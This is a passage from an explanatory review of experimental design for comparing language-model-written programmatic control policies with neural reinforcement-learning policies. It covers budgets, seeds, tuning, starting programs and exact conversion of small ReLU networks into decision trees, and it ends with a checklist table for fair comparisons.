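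But the networks were weak. Agents that moved at random lasted 864 steps. The best networks lasted only 212 steps longer than that, while the programs lasted 413 steps longer. Networks that evolved without learning did worse than the random agents, which suggests that the evolutionary part of the neural method was not working well.

Following the 1991 design, each network had a single layer. Each of its two outputs was based on one weighted sum of 28 inputs, so a nearby tree always shifted the output in the same direction. The network could not learn to approach a tree when a carnivore was close and ignore it otherwise. The programs were also small, with two blended if-clauses, each with fixed preferences among the four directions. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also replaced the network that estimated how well an agent was doing with a program of the same kind, so the 202-step difference reflects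 more than the form of the policy.

By the formula above, about 90 trials per method would have been enough to detect this difference. The other 3,900 narrowed the interval but gave no information about how a modern deep network would perform. Testing a PPO network with two or three layers and the same 28 inputs would have been more useful.

### What counts as an equal budget

Two methods can have equal budgets in one unit, such as episodes, but very different budgets in another, such as steps. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a maze in which one agent explores for 9,999 steps during its first episode while another finds the goal in 100. Counted in episodes, their experience is equal. By the second episode, the first agent may look like the much faster learner, though it has had about 100 times as much practice.

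Episode budgets can favour programs in tasks such as Hopper, where a fall ends the episode. Suppose a program written by a language model stays up for all 1,000 steps, while an untrained network falls after about 20. Until the network improves, the program gets about 50 times as much experience per episode.

Comparing methods by elapsed time instead of environment steps can reverse the ranking again. The Breakout program that Claude 3.5 Sonnet revised needed few environment steps but took longer than an optimised PPO set-up. The number of steps matters most with a real robot or a compute-heavy simulation, and matters less than elapsed time when the simulator is fast.

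Language-model calls are harder to convert into environment steps, because a call uses none but the model's training data may have covered the task. Human work is even harder to convert and often goes unreported. The PID sketch in NDPS, the hand-written controller in PROPEL and the commands in microRTS all replaced search that a network still had to do.

Tuning also takes compute that is easy to overlook, and it can change which method scores higher. In *CRAX*, lowering PPO's clipping range from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three PPO-based methods on one task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, enough to overtake a rival method. A comparison at the original setting would have reflected the tuning as much as the difference between the methods. Patterson and colleagues recommend tuning each method over a set of options, then running the chosen settings again with new seeds. Otherwise, luck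 inflates the reported score, as it does when only the best of 20 episodes is reported.

### Flow control with equal simulation budgets

Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026) matched budgets more carefully than most studies in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*. In flow control, a policy adjusts jets, heaters or moving walls to change how a fluid behaves, for instance to reduce the drag on a cylinder. The simulations take a lot of computation, so it makes sense to set the budget in environment steps.

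Each coding agent had as many steps as the networks, and steps from runs it stopped early still counted. The programs and networks used the same observations, actions and rewards. The agents were not allowed to write neural networks, read hidden variables or copy the simulator to plan ahead, as Weng's MuJoCo program apparently did.

The best program scored higher than the best of PPO, SAC and TD3 on 8 of 13 tasks, equalled it on 2 and scored lower on 3. If programs and networks were equally likely to win each of the 11 tasks that were not tied, programs would win at least 8 of them about 11 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that programs are competitive here, but weaker evidence that they are better. One of the programs' clearest wins was in a turbulent channel, where the program reduced drag by almost 40 per cent and the best network by about 30 per cent.

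Some of the programs contain a recognisable physical idea. One, which controls jets that flatten waves in a falling liquid film, measures the shape of each wave upstream and acts 11 steps later, roughly when the wave arrives. Two others ignore their observations entirely. One of these mixes a fluid by switching between two wall movements every 42 steps. A fixed schedule like this works only if every episode unfolds in much the same way, so a good score on such a task is little evidence of how well a policy reacts.

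The result also depended on the coding agent. On seven of the tasks, average scores were 1.13 for Codex with GPT-5.5, 0.98 for Claude Fable 5, 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.50 for Gemini 3 Pro, apparently on a scale where the best network scores 1. A study that used only Gemini would have reported a clear lead for the networks.

The length of the test also mattered. On one cylinder task, the program scored slightly below the best network over the usual 80 steps. When Garnier and colleagues extended the test to 400 steps, the PPO policy became unstable soon after step 80, while the program and the SAC policy stayed stable.

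Codex cost an average of $11.90 per task. Sixteen independent searches, enough to detect a gap as large as the spread between runs, would cost about $190 per task in language-model fees. The simulations would cost extra, but language-model fees are no longer a good reason to run a search only once.

### Equal episodes and a head start

*Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025, published at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations) compares programs with PPO using the same number of episodes for each. Its method, MLES, keeps a pool of 16 programs. GPT-4o-mini writes new versions of selected programs based on their code and images of their behaviour. Each search used 2,000 calls to the model, which corresponds to 10,000 episodes on LunarLander and 8,000 on CarRacing, a driving task with pixel observations.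 The table gives averages over five runs. A LunarLander score above 1 means a successful landing from every starting position, and a perfect CarRacing score is 100.

| Policy | LunarLander, training | LunarLander, test | CarRacing, training | CarRacing, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO network | 1.032 | 0.846 | 99.2 | 94.5 |
| MLES program | 1.090 | 0.819 | 98.1 | 96.4 |
| Starting programs | 0.629 | 0.653 | 17.8 | 17.6 |
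| Gap | −0.058 | +0.027 | +1.1 | −1.8 |

MLES and PPO performed about equally well, and the gap between them changes sign between training and test on both tasks. Training used only five landings and four race tracks, so a policy could fit their particular details. The test scores are therefore the better measure, but the paper's main table gives no error range for them, and with five runs these small differences could easily be chance.

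Unlike PPO, MLES began with working programs. Without them, its training score on LunarLander fell from 1.090 to 0.667, which was barely above the starting programs' own score and would have put it 0.365 behind PPO. With the newer GPT-5-mini and no starting programs, MLES scored 1.013, almost level with PPO. On CarRacing, MLES with GPT-5-mini scored 100 with or without the starting programs. The benefit of starting programs therefore depends on the language model, and it may shrink as models improve.

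### 128 episodes without a neural baseline

*EvoPolicyGym* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that avoids several of these problems. A coding agent has 128 episodes to improve a program. The benchmark then picks the version that does best on 16 hidden cases and scores it on 32 others, which removes most of the advantage of choosing a version that scored well by luck. But each result comes from a single search, so it is unclear how much the score would change if the search were repeated.

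The benchmark has no neural baselines. Wang and colleagues argue that 128 episodes are far too few for standard reinforcement learning to converge. That is true, but a network can beat the programs without converging. On HalfCheetah, the best of four coding agents scored 606 after 128 episodes, or 128,000 steps if each episode has the usual 1,000. SAC scored 1,401 after 100,000 steps in the separate study mentioned in the first MuJoCo section. On Ant, the best program scored 990, about what a policy earns by standing still for 1,000 steps. Short budgets usually favour programs, but these two tasks suggest there are exceptions.

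### Turning a small network into a program

When a program imitates a teacher, its gap with a large, well-trained network has two parts:

G = [J(large network) − J(teacher)] + [J(teacher) − J(program)]

The measured gap is the return lost by using a teacher weaker than the deep RL policy, plus the return lost when the program imitates that teacher. On HalfCheetah, Qiu and Zhu's large SAC network was itself the teacher, so the whole gap came from imitation.

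Orfanos and Lelis remove the second bracket. They train a small network with PPO or SAC, then rewrite it exactly as an oblique decision tree. This works because of the ReLU function, max(0, z), which many networks apply to each neuron's weighted sum z. A ReLU neuron is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs z. Once we know which neurons are on, the whole network reduces to a single linear formula.

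Take an invented network with one input, x, and two hidden neurons:

output = 3 · max(0, x − 1) − 2 · max(0, 2 − x) + 1

The equivalent program tests each neuron in turn:

```
if x − 1 > 0:
    if 2 − x > 0: output 5x − 6
    else: output 3x − 2
else: output 2x − 3
```

At x = 1.5, both neurons are on. The network's output is 1.5 − 1 + 1 = 1.5, and the program's is 7.5 − 6 = 1.5. The program needs only three formulas because the two neurons are never both off.

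Orfanos and Lelis prove that the full tree always gives the same output as the network, so the return gap between them is zero. One hidden neuron was enough to solve a continuous version of MountainCar. The resulting program amounts to "if the car is moving left, accelerate left; otherwise accelerate right" and scores 92.2, above the 90 that counts as solved.

The MuJoCo tasks need more neurons. The table compares the converted networks with networks of hundreds of neurons from Qiu and Zhu's study.

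| Task | Large network | Program from 6 neurons | Program from 32 neurons | G, 32 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 14,627 | 7,741 | 11,428 | 3,199 |
| Hopper | 3,634 | 3,715 | 3,749 | −115 |
| Walker2d | 4,752 | 4,797 | 5,238 | −486 |
| Ant | 5,786 | 4,263 | 5,665 | 121 |
| Swimmer | 335 | 366 | 271 | 64 |

These gaps are approximate because the small networks trained for 4 million steps on the first four tasks and the large ones for 3 million, and because each average comes from only three to five runs. Even so, an exact copy of a weak teacher can score higher than a poor copy of a strong one. On HalfCheetah, a program derived from six neurons scored more than twice the 3,569 scored by the program that imitated the large network.

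More neurons make the program much harder to read. A tree for n neurons has up to 2ⁿ branches, which is 64 for 6 neurons and about 4 billion for 32. Orfanos and Lelis therefore keep only the branches that the policy uses in practice, which still leaves about 2,000 for HalfCheetah. Each branch needs 108 numbers to set the six torques, so the whole program needs more than 200,000. The original network needs fewer than 800 if its 32 neurons form a single layer. With branches removed, the program also no longer matches the network exactly in situations that did not come up before.

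The method can't produce loops, so it would not help with the Karel tasks that need them. But it shows that on some tasks the measured gap depends more on the size of the policy than on whether it is code or a network. A fair study of readable programs should compare them with a network of similar size as well as a large one.

### A fair comparison

| Choice | A fair design | What can go wrong otherwise |
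|---|---|---|
| Seeds | At least 16 runs per method to detect a gap as large as the spread between runs, and 63 for a gap half as large | Three runs of a network that crashes 40 per cent of the time show no crashes 22 per cent of the time |
| Failed runs | Report the failure rate next to the mean and its interval | A median hides failures in up to half of the runs |
| Selection | Choose the policy on one set of episodes and score it on another | The best of 20 noisy scores is almost two standard deviations too high |
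| Tuning | Give both methods the same tuning effort, then rerun the chosen settings with new seeds | One PPO setting more than doubled the reward on a *CRAX* task |
| Training budget | Match environment steps, and also report elapsed time, language-model calls and cost | An episode budget gives more experience to policies with long episodes |
| Starting point | Offer the same controller or starting program to both methods, and also test both without it | MLES leads PPO on LunarLander with its starting programs and trails without them |
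| Language model | Repeat the search with several models | Average scores in flow control ranged from 0.50 to 1.13 |
| Teacher | Report the teacher's return, and use the strongest available network as a separate baseline | A program can match a weak teacher and still be far behind a good network |
| Size | Include a small network and a linear policy | The cost of a small policy looks like a cost of writing it as code |
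| Observations and actions | Give both policies the same inputs and the same commands | The gap also measures the help that one policy received |
| Reward and test length | Score both on the real goal, on new tasks and over longer episodes | A fast policy can earn more reward in training and crash on a new track |
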